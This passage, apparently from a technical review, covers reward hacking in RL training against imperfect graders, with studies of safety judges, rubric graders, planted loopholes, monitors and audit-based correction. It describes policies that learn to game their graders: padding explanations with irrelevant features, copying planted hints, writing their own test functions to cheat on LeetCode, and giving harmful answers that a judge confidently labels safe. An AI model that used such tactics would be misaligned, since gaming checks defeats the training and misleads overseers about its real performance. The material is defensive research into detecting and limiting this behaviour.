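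Routing also doesn't correct mistakes that the weaker grader makes confidently. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the better style, the reward model's accuracy was 44.9% on its own and 65.3% at the highest level of routing. DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.9% when it judged every comparison. Because DeepSeek-R1 judged the routed comparisons in both setups, the remaining 13.6-point gap comes almost entirely from comparisons that the reward model was confident enough to keep. Zhu and colleagues saw a smaller version of the same problem. Their threshold corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of the first verdict, but also reflecting on the cases above it would have raised accuracy by another 1.8 points.

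## Checking whether exploitation has stopped or moved

Some flawed answers pass even a strict confidence gate. What training does to them depends largely on how many correct answers they compete with.

Suppose the theorem laboratory has dropped every proof the checker is unsure about. The rest fall into three groups: correct proofs that the checker accepts, flawed proofs that it accepts (the confident errors), and proofs that it rejects. Training then raises the odds of each accepted proof relative to a rejected one by a factor of 50.

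| | Easy theorem, before | Easy theorem, after | Hard theorem, before | Hard theorem, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 92.7% | 1% | 20.2% |
| Confident errors | 2% | 4.6% | 2% | 40.5% |
| Rejected | 58% | 2.7% | 97% | 39.3% |

For the easy theorem, the calculation multiplies 40 and 2 by 50, leaves 58 as it is, and divides each result by the new total of 2,158. (Training with a penalty for moving away from the original policy tends toward a result of this form. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the odds by e^(1/β), which is about 50 when β is 0.256.)

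The gate lets through the same 2% of confident errors on both theorems. The policy ends up nearly always right on the easy theorem, but on the hard one its most likely output becomes a flawed proof that the grader confidently accepts.

More training would not fix this, because the update treats all accepted proofs alike. The ratio of correct proofs to confident errors stays at 20 to 1 on the easy theorem and 1 to 2 on the hard one. As the factor grew beyond 50, confident errors would level off at 4.8% on the easy theorem and 66.7% on the hard one. A gate therefore protects least where correct answers are rarer than confident errors, which will mostly be on hard problems. This is a reason to combine the gate with a difficulty limit.

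An average over all theorems can hide errors on the hard ones. With 90 easy theorems and 10 hard ones, only about 5% of the accepted proofs are flawed before training. After training, the 10 hard theorems account for nearly half of all confident errors. This is another reason to measure errors separately at each level of difficulty.

In this example confident errors always become more common. Real training can do better, for instance if the policy learns something that makes every kind of flawed answer rarer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are bad before training, including 10 confident errors, and that 30 are bad afterward. If 6 of those 30 are confident errors, the result is concentration, because confident errors have doubled as a share of bad answers, from 10% to 20%, but fallen in number. If 15 of the 30 are confident errors, the result is escape, because there are more of them than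 before.

### A safety judge as the source of reward

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities in *Jev-as-a-Reward* while training chat models to avoid harmful answers. Their main judge, Jev, is a commercial model that takes a prompt, a response and a fixed yes/no question, and returns only the probability p that the answer is yes. Here the question was whether the response meaningfully helps someone cause harm. Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p.

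Lee and colleagues set the gate at 93% confidence, the lowest threshold at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled examples. The observed accuracy was 95.9%, but with so few examples the true figure could be around 90%. Responses below the gate can go to a stronger judge, but that judge doesn't check harmful responses that Jev confidently labels safe.

Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) in WildGuardTest, a set of responses with human labels, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the gate to 99% would have cut these misses to 1.9%, but 63% of all responses would then have needed the stronger judge, compared with 19% at the original gate. A newer version of Jev still made 29 confident misses on the same data.

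The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Lee and colleagues trained each with GRPO for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses to each prompt. Harmful requests made up 40% of the prompts, and the rest were borderline or ordinary requests. They compared six ways of rewarding the policy:

- **Probability:** a response to a harmful prompt earns 1 − p.
- **Probability plus helpfulness:** the same, with an added reward for helpful answers to the other prompts.
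- **Yes/no:** the response earns 1 if p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
- **Routing:** responses below the gate go to GPT-4o-mini, whose yes/no verdict sets their reward, and the others earn 1 − p.
- **GPT-4o-mini only:** its yes/no verdict sets the reward for every response to a harmful prompt.
- **WildGuard:** an open safety classifier replaces Jev, and its probability sets the reward.

None of these conditions withholds reward. The probability reward uses every verdict, including those with p near 0.5, and the gate only sorts responses for measurement. Only the routing condition treats uncertain responses differently, and it gives them another judge's score instead of dropping them, which changes the policy's incentives as described in the previous section. The experiments therefore show what can happen to confident errors under training, but not how much withholding reward would help.

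To count the errors, Lee and colleagues had two more judges, Qwen3Guard as the main reference and gpt-oss-120b as the second, score the training responses without affecting the reward. The share of passed harm is the fraction of harmful responses that the training judge confidently labels safe. The amount is the same count divided by the number of all responses to harmful prompts. A rising share with a falling amount is concentration, and a rising amount is escape. Lee and colleagues recommend rejecting a judge or a form of reward if the amount rises significantly and accepting it if the amount falls significantly. If neither happens, they recommend asking people to check.

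These are the results for Llama with Qwen3Guard as the reference, from the first 50 steps to the last 150:

| Reward | Amount, run 1 | Amount, run 2 | Share, run 1 | Share, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.48% → 0.54% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 12.5% → 32.1% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.25% → 0.47% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 16.1% → 15.2% | 10.9% → 27.8% |
| Yes/no | 2.41% → 3.93% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 10.3% → 30.2% |
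| Routing | 1.58% → 2.59% | 1.65% → 2.27% | 14.2% → 18.1% | 11.0% → 19.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini only | 1.67% → 2.71% | 2.17% → 2.60% | 12.4% → 26.2% | 10.4% → 19.8% |

With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs on the two policies, including three Llama runs with different training settings, and seven of the decreases were significant. The share rose in nine of the 11. Training removed the harm that Jev detected faster than the harm it missed, so the remaining harm was concentrated in Jev's confident errors. With gpt-oss as the reference, the amount fell in ten of the 11 runs.

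The yes/no reward came from the same judge and led to escape. Passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, both significant increases. In the second run, total harmful responses fell from 19.5% to 12.4%, but those the judge confidently passed nearly doubled. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, also fell, from 28.7% for the original model to about 16% or 17%. A laboratory that tracked only total harm, or only the benchmark, would have missed the escape.

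### Why a yes/no reward may be worse

The advantage formula suggests an explanation, although Lee and colleagues did not test it directly. Suppose the policy answers a harmful prompt with seven refusals and one harmful response. Jev gives each refusal a p of 0.01 and the harmful response a p of 0.05, so it confidently classifies all eight as safe. With the probability reward, each refusal earns 0.99 and the harmful response earns 0.95. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so the harmful response gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had earned 0. With the yes/no reward, all eight earn 1, so the policy learns nothing from them.

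A graded score can therefore push against a confident error if the judge scores it even slightly lower than a good answer. Graded scores also waste fewer groups. On Llama, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of the harmful-prompt groups with the yes/no reward, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability reward. The theorem laboratory might do better to keep the checker's score for proofs that pass the gate than to turn each confident verdict into a 1 or a 0. A risk is that the formula magnifies meaningless differences in score as readily as meaningful ones.

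The evidence for the explanation is incomplete. The two conditions that used GPT-4o-mini's yes/no verdicts also raised passed harm on Llama, but not significantly. On Qwen, passed harm fell slightly in all four runs that used those verdicts. Lee and colleagues didn't try Jev's yes/no reward on Qwen. Each main condition had only two runs, both models were small, and checkpoints from a single run often differed more than the conditions did.

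In a breakdown made after the fact, the increase with the yes/no reward was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points. These made up a tenth of the harmful prompts, so about two-thirds of the total increase came from the rest, where the rise of 1.1 or 1.2 points was not significant. The second reference judge found no significant change on the health prompts.

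### Why safety may be an easy case

A refusal is a correct answer to almost any harmful request, and both models could already refuse. In Llama's two standard runs with the probability reward, only 10% and 14% of responses to harmful prompts were harmful in the first 50 steps. The task resembles the easy theorem, where there are many correct answers to compete with confident errors.

Refusing also reduces helpfulness. After training with the probability reward, Llama's answers to ordinary instructions won 23% and 34% of comparisons with the original model's. Adding the helpfulness term raised these rates to 59% and 53%, and passed harm still fell, so making Llama safer did not require making its answers worse. The term also helped Qwen, but its answers remained worse than the original model's.

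Mathematics has no equivalent of a refusal, and the outcome there can be much worse. Wang's experiments, described earlier, illustrate this, although they used no gate. With a judge of 3 billion parameters, the share of the smaller policy's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Accepted wrong answers therefore rose from at most 57% of all answers to at least 66%, as in escape.

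Wang also repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their verdicts. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with correct rewards, so some of its trouble may have come from learning poorly in so short a run.

### Who checks the judge?

Lee and colleagues found escape when they used gpt-oss as the reference judge, but not when they used Qwen3Guard. With WildGuard supplying the reward, the amount of passed harm stayed flat according to Qwen3Guard. According to gpt-oss, it rose significantly in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%, and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. Most of the responses behind the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. No person checked them, but their description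 suggests that gpt-oss judged them more accurately. A laboratory using Qwen3Guard as its only reference would have missed the increase.

Two human annotators read 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev with the probability reward. In this sample, Qwen3Guard flagged 60 responses as unsafe or controversial that Jev had confidently passed. The final human label was "harmful" for only eight of these 60 (13.3%). Judged by the human labels, Qwen3Guard overstated the number of confident errors by a factor of seven to nine.

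The responses that both judges passed were almost always harmless, with an estimated 0.1% harmful. But this group is so much larger than the flagged one that it may contain about as many confident errors. (The estimate depends on just two harmful responses.)

Ten of the confidently passed responses in the whole sample had a final label of harmful. GPT-4o-mini, which judges uncertain cases in the routing condition, caught none of them. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one, the same response in both cases.

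This could mean that even the best judges share Jev's blind spot, or that the ten responses were borderline and the human label was too strict. The annotators agreed only a little more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they never both called any of the ten harmful. The audit cannot show which explanation is right. It also cannot confirm that confident errors became rarer, because it sampled only the end of training. That finding still depends on the reference judges, and it holds only if their tendency to overstate stayed roughly constant during the run.

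WildGuardTest provides better evidence of shared blind spots because its human labels existed beforehand. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, confidently missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had missed, compared with about three expected if their mistakes were independent. WildGuard missed 16 of the 30.

A stronger judge is more useful where Jev is unsure. Among the audited responses below the gate, GPT-4o-mini caught seven of nine harmful ones and GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight, but GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless ones, compared with 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These false alarms may help explain why the policies trained with routing refused so much. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, they refused 50% and 39% of the time, but they were not clearly safer than the policies trained with the probability reward, which refused 26% and 16% of the time.

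### Random and systematic errors

Whether a confident error spreads also depends on whether the policy can learn to produce it. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on another property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

The basic update pushes an answer up or down according to

acceptance rate of that kind of answer − mean acceptance rate in the group.

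If the grader's errors are random, its acceptance rate is higher by J for correct proofs than for flawed ones, so training reinforces correct proofs more as long as J is positive. When J is zero, the reward gives the policy no information about which proofs are correct, and when J is negative, training reinforces flawed proofs more.

The checker from the earlier example accepted 70% of correct proofs and 30% of flawed ones. Suppose a tenth of the flawed proofs are written in a style that it accepts 95% of the time, and it accepts the other flawed proofs about 23% of the time. The overall error rates are the same and J is still 0.4, but the checker now accepts flawed proofs in that style more often than correct ones, so training favours the style over everything else.

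Policies can tolerate a surprising amount of random error. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although rewards with a J of 0.4 should only slow learning.

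A grader's errors can also follow a pattern that the policy cannot exploit, for example when they are tied to particular problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a run on programming tasks in which weak tests added 8.4 points to the training reward but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps.

The errors that get through a confidence gate are probably the more dangerous ones. If a checker is 50% sure that a flawed proof is correct, a small change in wording may reverse its verdict, so the policy can't rely on the error. If the checker is 99% sure, it will probably accept similar flawed proofs too. The gate then leaves fewer errors, but the remaining ones are easier for the policy to learn to exploit.

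### Graders degraded in known ways

A controlled experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) supports the distinction and adds to it. A policy with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, with 124,416 possible combinations. A good explanation cites all the features that decided the outcome and no others. A program could list those features, so it could calculate the true reward exactly.

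They then damaged the grader in seven ways, trained a policy against each version, and tracked the true score throughout. The policy's true score before this training was 0.731. Where there are two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Grader | True score after 150 steps |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
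| Checks only whether relevant features are missing | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision itself | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% at random | 0.641 |
| Uses an outdated copy of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |

Neither the second nor the third grader deducted points for irrelevant features, and the policy learned to exploit this by citing nearly everything. In the first run with the second grader, that grader gave the final explanations a score of 0.940, but their true score was 0.667. In one late example, the policy cited eight features for a decision that depended on three.

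Checking only the decision did not work either, but for a different reason. The policy already got nearly every decision right, so all its explanations earned full marks and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Random misreadings produced no padding, but they did harm the policy, which ended below its starting point. Each explanation involves ten features, so a 15% error rate per feature corrupts about 80% of explanations. The outdated rules were less harmful than they look. Deleting the most important rule changes 10% of all decisions, but a grader with a missing rule still ranked explanations nearly correctly, and GRPO learns mostly from rankings.

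Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured each grader's selection error s, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They found that the loss in true score was roughly

loss = b × s × u,

where u is the share of training steps with any learning signal. The multiplier b was 1.81 for graders that scored explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. A generous grader did over twice as much harm for the same amount of misranking, because it rewarded a bad habit within the policy's reach, while a harsh one mostly wasted good examples.

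The pattern recurred in repeat experiments with other software and a second model, but the measured values differed. The loss with the grader that checked only for sufficient features was 0.218 in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten new ones. The ratio between generous and harsh graders was 3.2 in the new runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The result favours a grader that errs toward rejection, but a laboratory can't use the formula to predict the size of a loss.

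### When the grader works through a list

Many open-ended tasks use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (gpt-oss-120b). They used a panel of three leading models as the reference.

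Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria on which the policy had just started to earn credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. This separated what the policy was learning at that point from mistakes it had made at the start.

| Grader | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

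With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Larger policies didn't help, and models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase of about 25 points under the weak medical grader.

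Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer implied or left out. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and the proportions hardly changed during training. A stronger grader of the same type may thus reduce exploitation without closing any particular route. (GPT-5.4 did the sorting, and it was also on the panel, so the categories are themselves a model's judgement. Each setup also had only one training run.)

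They also found exploitation that no check of the grader's verdicts would catch. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts when it judged overall quality without one. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. The grader can therefore be confident and right about every rubric item while the reward still trains the policy to give worse answers.

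A panel of three leading models is expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The measure is the average, per token, of

log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric).

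This measure is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being prompted. With the weak grader, it stopped improving midway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked, and nothing in the training reward indicated this. Across the four main runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. It can help in deciding when to stop training, but it doesn't identify which credits were wrong. The theorem laboratory would also need a substitute for the rubric.

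### Predicting which flaw comes first

A grader may have many flaws that a policy never discovers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed that a policy first exploits the flaw with the highest exposure:

exposure = answers per step × how often the policy produces the flaw × how often the judge accepts it.

If a policy writes 256 answers per step, produces a certain kind of empty answer 2% of the time, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is about 3 rewarded answers per step. A flaw that the judge always accepts but the policy never produces has an exposure of zero.

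They studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no real mathematics but that some judges accept, such as bare claims of correctness. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote such answers by itself only 19 times in 174,760. So they first fine-tuned it on examples that included each kind at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, and varied which kinds were common. Then they trained it on mathematics problems with one of seven judges as the only source of reward. A separate program compared answers with the key to detect when the judge was accepting wrong ones.

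The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the correct flaw in six of those runs, and the policy's own tendency alone in two. Six further runs used only two flaws, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures. Exposure predicted the correct flaw in all six.

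This helps explain why a fine-tuned verifier in Huang and colleagues' work was exploited in training even though it had a better record than the model it came from. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted each of two of the planted flaws on more than 60% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

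Blocking the flaw that a policy had exploited first moved the exploitation to another flaw. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of answer. In two runs, the rule blocked the flaw that the policy had originally exploited first, and the policy found a different one with a delay of only 10 and 20 steps. In the other two, the rule blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same flaw as before. Even without a rule, the policy sometimes switched later in a run to a flaw that the judge accepted more often.

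Lyu and colleagues found that the policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set. One run in each pair used hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the other used easy problems, which it solved five to seven times. The policy exploited the judge in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy runs.

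The judges accepted the planted flaws as often on easy problems as on hard ones. But the advantage of an accepted answer falls as the group's acceptance rate q rises, roughly as √((1 − q)/q). On hard problems the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, and each accepted answer had an advantage between 1.7 and 2.0. On easy problems they accepted about two-thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 or 0.8. A flaw that works half the time is therefore accepted more often than the average answer to a hard problem, but less often than the average answer to an easy one.

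This is the most direct evidence for adding a difficulty limit to a gate, but it is limited. The two sets differed in problem source as well as difficulty, and the planted flaws were crude compared with a subtle gap in a proof. The experiments also used one small policy, and the control runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

The theorem laboratory could make a similar forecast before training by sampling proofs from the starting policy, counting how often each known flaw appears, and measuring how often the checker confidently accepts it. In the main runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.9 took hold within 300 steps. Such a flaw could still take hold in a longer run, because the flaws that did take hold had first collected between 234 and 804 rewards. The invented lemma from the earlier example appeared in one proof in 4,000, or 0.064 times per step at 256 proofs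 per step. At that rate it would need roughly 3,700 to 12,600 steps to collect as many rewards, and fewer once training began to make it more common. The laboratory could make this forecast only if it already knew about the lemma. Whether the records of a training run could reveal an unknown flaw is a question for auditing.

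## Auditing the answers the grader accepts

The theorem laboratory can record every proof the policy writes, along with the checker's verdict and confidence. In that record, a flawed proof that uses the invented lemma looks the same as a correct proof accepted with equal confidence. A stricter gate doesn't separate them, because it relies on the same mistaken confidence score. To find such errors, the laboratory has to audit accepted proofs using a source more trustworthy than the checker.

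In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin show mathematically why the record is not enough and propose a way to use audits in training.

### How accepted errors gain ground

Each of the policy's answers is a correct answer (G), an accepted error (H) or a rejected answer (N). This division assumes that the grader accepts every correct answer. The grader accepts an answer with probability p, and a share q of the accepted answers are wrong. With a confidence gate, "accepts" means "accepts with confidence above the gate", and the accepted errors are the confident errors.

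The average reward equals the acceptance rate, p, and does not depend on q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose p rises from 50% to 60%. If q rises from 20% to 30%, accepted answers that are correct rise from 40% to 42% of all answers. If q rises from 20% to 40%, they fall to 36%. The average reward is 0.6 in both cases.

To describe how q changes, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a small change to the policy's weights raises the log-probability of each group fastest. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, the odds that an accepted answer is wrong change at the rate

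d/dt log(p_H / p_G) = p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² ],

where p_H and p_G are the probabilities of accepted errors and correct answers.

The first term in the brackets is "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose correct proofs cite more lemmas than rejected ones, and flawed proofs that the checker accepts cite even more. Learning to cite more lemmas then favours the flawed proofs most. If the flawed proofs cite fewer lemmas than the correct ones, the term can be negative and discourage the flawed proofs.

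The other term, "hack bias", is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training favours them more as that share grows.

In one of the paper's simulations, leakage starts at −1 and hack bias starts at 4q, where q is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. If q is 10%, the sum is −0.6 and the wrong share begins to shrink. The sum is +0.2 at 30% and +1 at 50%, so in both cases the wrong share begins to grow. Over the whole simulation, correctness rose in the 10% case, rose and then fell in the 30% case, and fell throughout in the 50% case. Both terms change as the policy changes, so the equation gives only the current rate of growth.

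In the simplest model, with one problem and one adjustable weight per group, the rate is (1 − p)(p_H − p_G). The wrong share then grows whenever accepted errors outnumber correct answers. In the earlier example, it would grow on the hard theorem (2% accepted errors against 1% correct answers) and shrink on the easy one (2% against 40%). That example kept the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers fixed because it described the ideal result of training with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Without the penalty, the result on the hard theorem could be even worse.

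### Why the training record is not enough

Suppose a monitor can see the complete record of training, including every answer, verdict and update, but has no other information about which answers are correct. The grader and the truth stay fixed, and any division of the accepted answers into correct and wrong ones counts as possible. Moya and colleagues prove three results under these assumptions:

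- The monitor cannot detect whether accepted errors exist. It is as likely to raise an alarm when there are none as when there are some.
- The monitor cannot reliably identify accepted errors, even if it knows that some exist. For any accepted answer, there is a possible truth under which the monitor labels that answer wrongly at least half the time.
- No adjustment to training that relies on the record alone can guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer.

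The proofs compare two imaginary worlds. In one, some of the accepted proofs are correct and the rest are flawed. In the other, every accepted proof has the opposite status. Both worlds have the same checker, the same starting policy and the same random choices. The policy therefore writes the same first proof in both, the checker gives the same verdict, and the update is the same. This repeats at every step, so the two training records are identical. A monitor that labels a proof correctly in one world must label it wrongly in the other, and an adjustment that removes flawed proofs in one world removes correct proofs in the other. (For detection, the comparison is with a world in which every accepted proof is correct.)

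The same argument applies to a penalty for moving away from the original policy, because the penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct. The penalty limits how far accepted errors can spread but doesn't prevent them from spreading. If K is the average KL divergence from the original policy, in nats, the probability of an accepted error can change by at most √(K/2), which is 10 percentage points when K is 0.02.

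These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible truth, including absurd ones in which sound proofs count as flawed. A monitor with some mathematical knowledge can exclude many of the absurd ones and may do well in practice. Lyu and colleagues, for example, could predict which flaw a policy would exploit because they already knew that certain kinds of answer contained no real mathematics. But such knowledge has to come from outside the record, and more verdicts from the same checker won't supply it.

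The paper's grader only accepts or rejects. Adding confidence scores alone would not help distinguish the two worlds. The checker would compute its confidence from the theorem and the proof, so each proof would get the same score in both worlds and the records would stay identical.

The grader's confidence becomes useful once mathematicians have measured how often its confident verdicts are right. If they find that at most 1% of the proofs it confidently accepts are flawed, they can rule out the possibility that half are. They still won't know which proofs are flawed, and among 10,000 accepted with confidence, it could be any group of up to 100.

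### Using audits to correct training

An audit breaks the tie between the two worlds because it reveals whether a particular accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use this information in a method called projected audit correction, which works as follows:

1. The policy writes a batch of answers and the grader scores them. Each accepted answer has the same chance ρ of an audit.
2. From the grader's scores, estimate g, the direction that raises acceptance fastest.
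3. From the audits, estimate h, the direction that raises accepted errors fastest. Each error found counts 1/ρ times, to stand in for the errors nobody audited.
4. Remove from h the part that lies along g, which leaves v = h − (g · h / |g|²) g.
5. Make the usual update, then take a step of about the same length in the direction opposite to v.

If the batch contains 12 accepted errors and ρ is one quarter, the audits find three on average, and each counts as four. The estimate is right on average but noisy, because the audits will find no errors in some batches and six in others.

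Step 4 protects correct answers, which have much in common with flawed ones, so training against flawed proofs can make both rarer. After step 4, the correction has no immediate effect on the acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so a correction that reduces accepted errors must increase accepted correct answers by the same amount. The usual update may still increase accepted errors, so they become rarer only if the correction outweighs that increase.

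This reasoning is exact only for very small steps and exact gradients, so the authors also tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table and write out the resulting 12. The grader checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. The authors first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 answers in each. The results table gives averages over five runs on new problems.

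| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With correction, half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 292.6 for auditing all of them. Results differ between the three audit rates by about as much as they vary between runs.

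The projection in step 4 affected the final result less than one might expect from the theory. A version without it ended at 98.4% correct with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter of the auditing. Projection mainly sped up improvement. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without.

The experiment made auditing easier in several ways. The task has a single obvious shortcut, which the authors planted. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, so most audits found an error. The audits were also perfectly accurate. In the theorem laboratory's example, the checker accepted 10,000 proofs with high confidence, and about ten of them used the invented lemma. Auditing a quarter of the accepted proofs would mean reading 2,500 to find two or three of those ten.

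### Which answers to audit for correction

Larger experiments suggest that the choice of which answers to audit matters a lot. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on LeetCode programming problems. The model could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the grader then ran. The auditor was the full test suite. At the start of training, the model cheated in about a quarter of its answers, and the budget was enough to audit a third of the answers the grader accepted.

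When Li and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest accepted answers first, cheating fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they audited groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, the policy was still cheating in 36% to 52% of its answers at the end. When they audited single answers at random, it was still cheating in 46% to 56%. The first method also used about half as many audits, because the number of accepted answers fell as cheating disappeared.

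The order matters because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when few others in its group are accepted, so an error that the audit misses does the most damage in those groups.

The penalty for a caught error matters too. Suppose the checker accepts two of eight proofs and both are flawed. They have advantages of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If an audit lowers both rewards from 1 to 0, all eight rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If it lowers them to −1, the two proofs get −1.73 and the others +0.58, which exactly reverses the push. In the LeetCode runs, targeting groups with few accepted answers helped only with this stronger penalty. (The reversal has a side effect, since it encourages the six rejected proofs, which may be flawed as well.)

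Random audits can still work if each error found is given extra weight to account for the errors missed, as in projected audit correction. Li and colleagues tried two such corrections on another task, an arithmetic puzzle. Both reduced cheating, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 points lower than with the targeted audits. They attribute this partly to the noise that the weighting adds.

All of these methods make the audit part of the reward, so a policy can learn to exploit the auditor's mistakes too. Li and colleagues assume that the auditor is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. The theorem laboratory can't assume this about its mathematicians when they read long proofs, so it should keep a separate set of audits that never influence training and use them only to measure errors.

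### Designing an audit that measures errors

For measurement, the laboratory should choose proofs at random, and every accepted proof must have some chance of being chosen. If the mathematicians read only proofs that look suspicious, they will miss flawed proofs that look sound, which are the ones training most encourages the policy to write.

The chance of an audit doesn't have to be equal for every proof. Many methods send uncertain cases to people, as in the routing described earlier. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that uses a weak safety judge's confidence to decide which responses people review, with a target for the share of unsafe responses that may be missed. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark with attacks designed to defeat automated judges, the judge's average confidence that a response was safe was 0.74 for safe responses and 0.05 for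 unsafe ones. Even so, two versions of the method missed slightly more unsafe responses than the target allowed.

Reinforcement learning also favours answers that fool the grader, so the laboratory should audit a larger share of the answers the grader accepts most confidently. Suppose the checker accepts 10,000 proofs, 4,000 of them with more than 99% confidence, and ten of those 4,000 use the invented lemma. If the mathematicians choose 600 of the 10,000 at random, they have a 46% chance of reading at least one of the ten. If they choose 400 at random from the most confident 4,000 and 200 from the rest, the chance rises to 65%.

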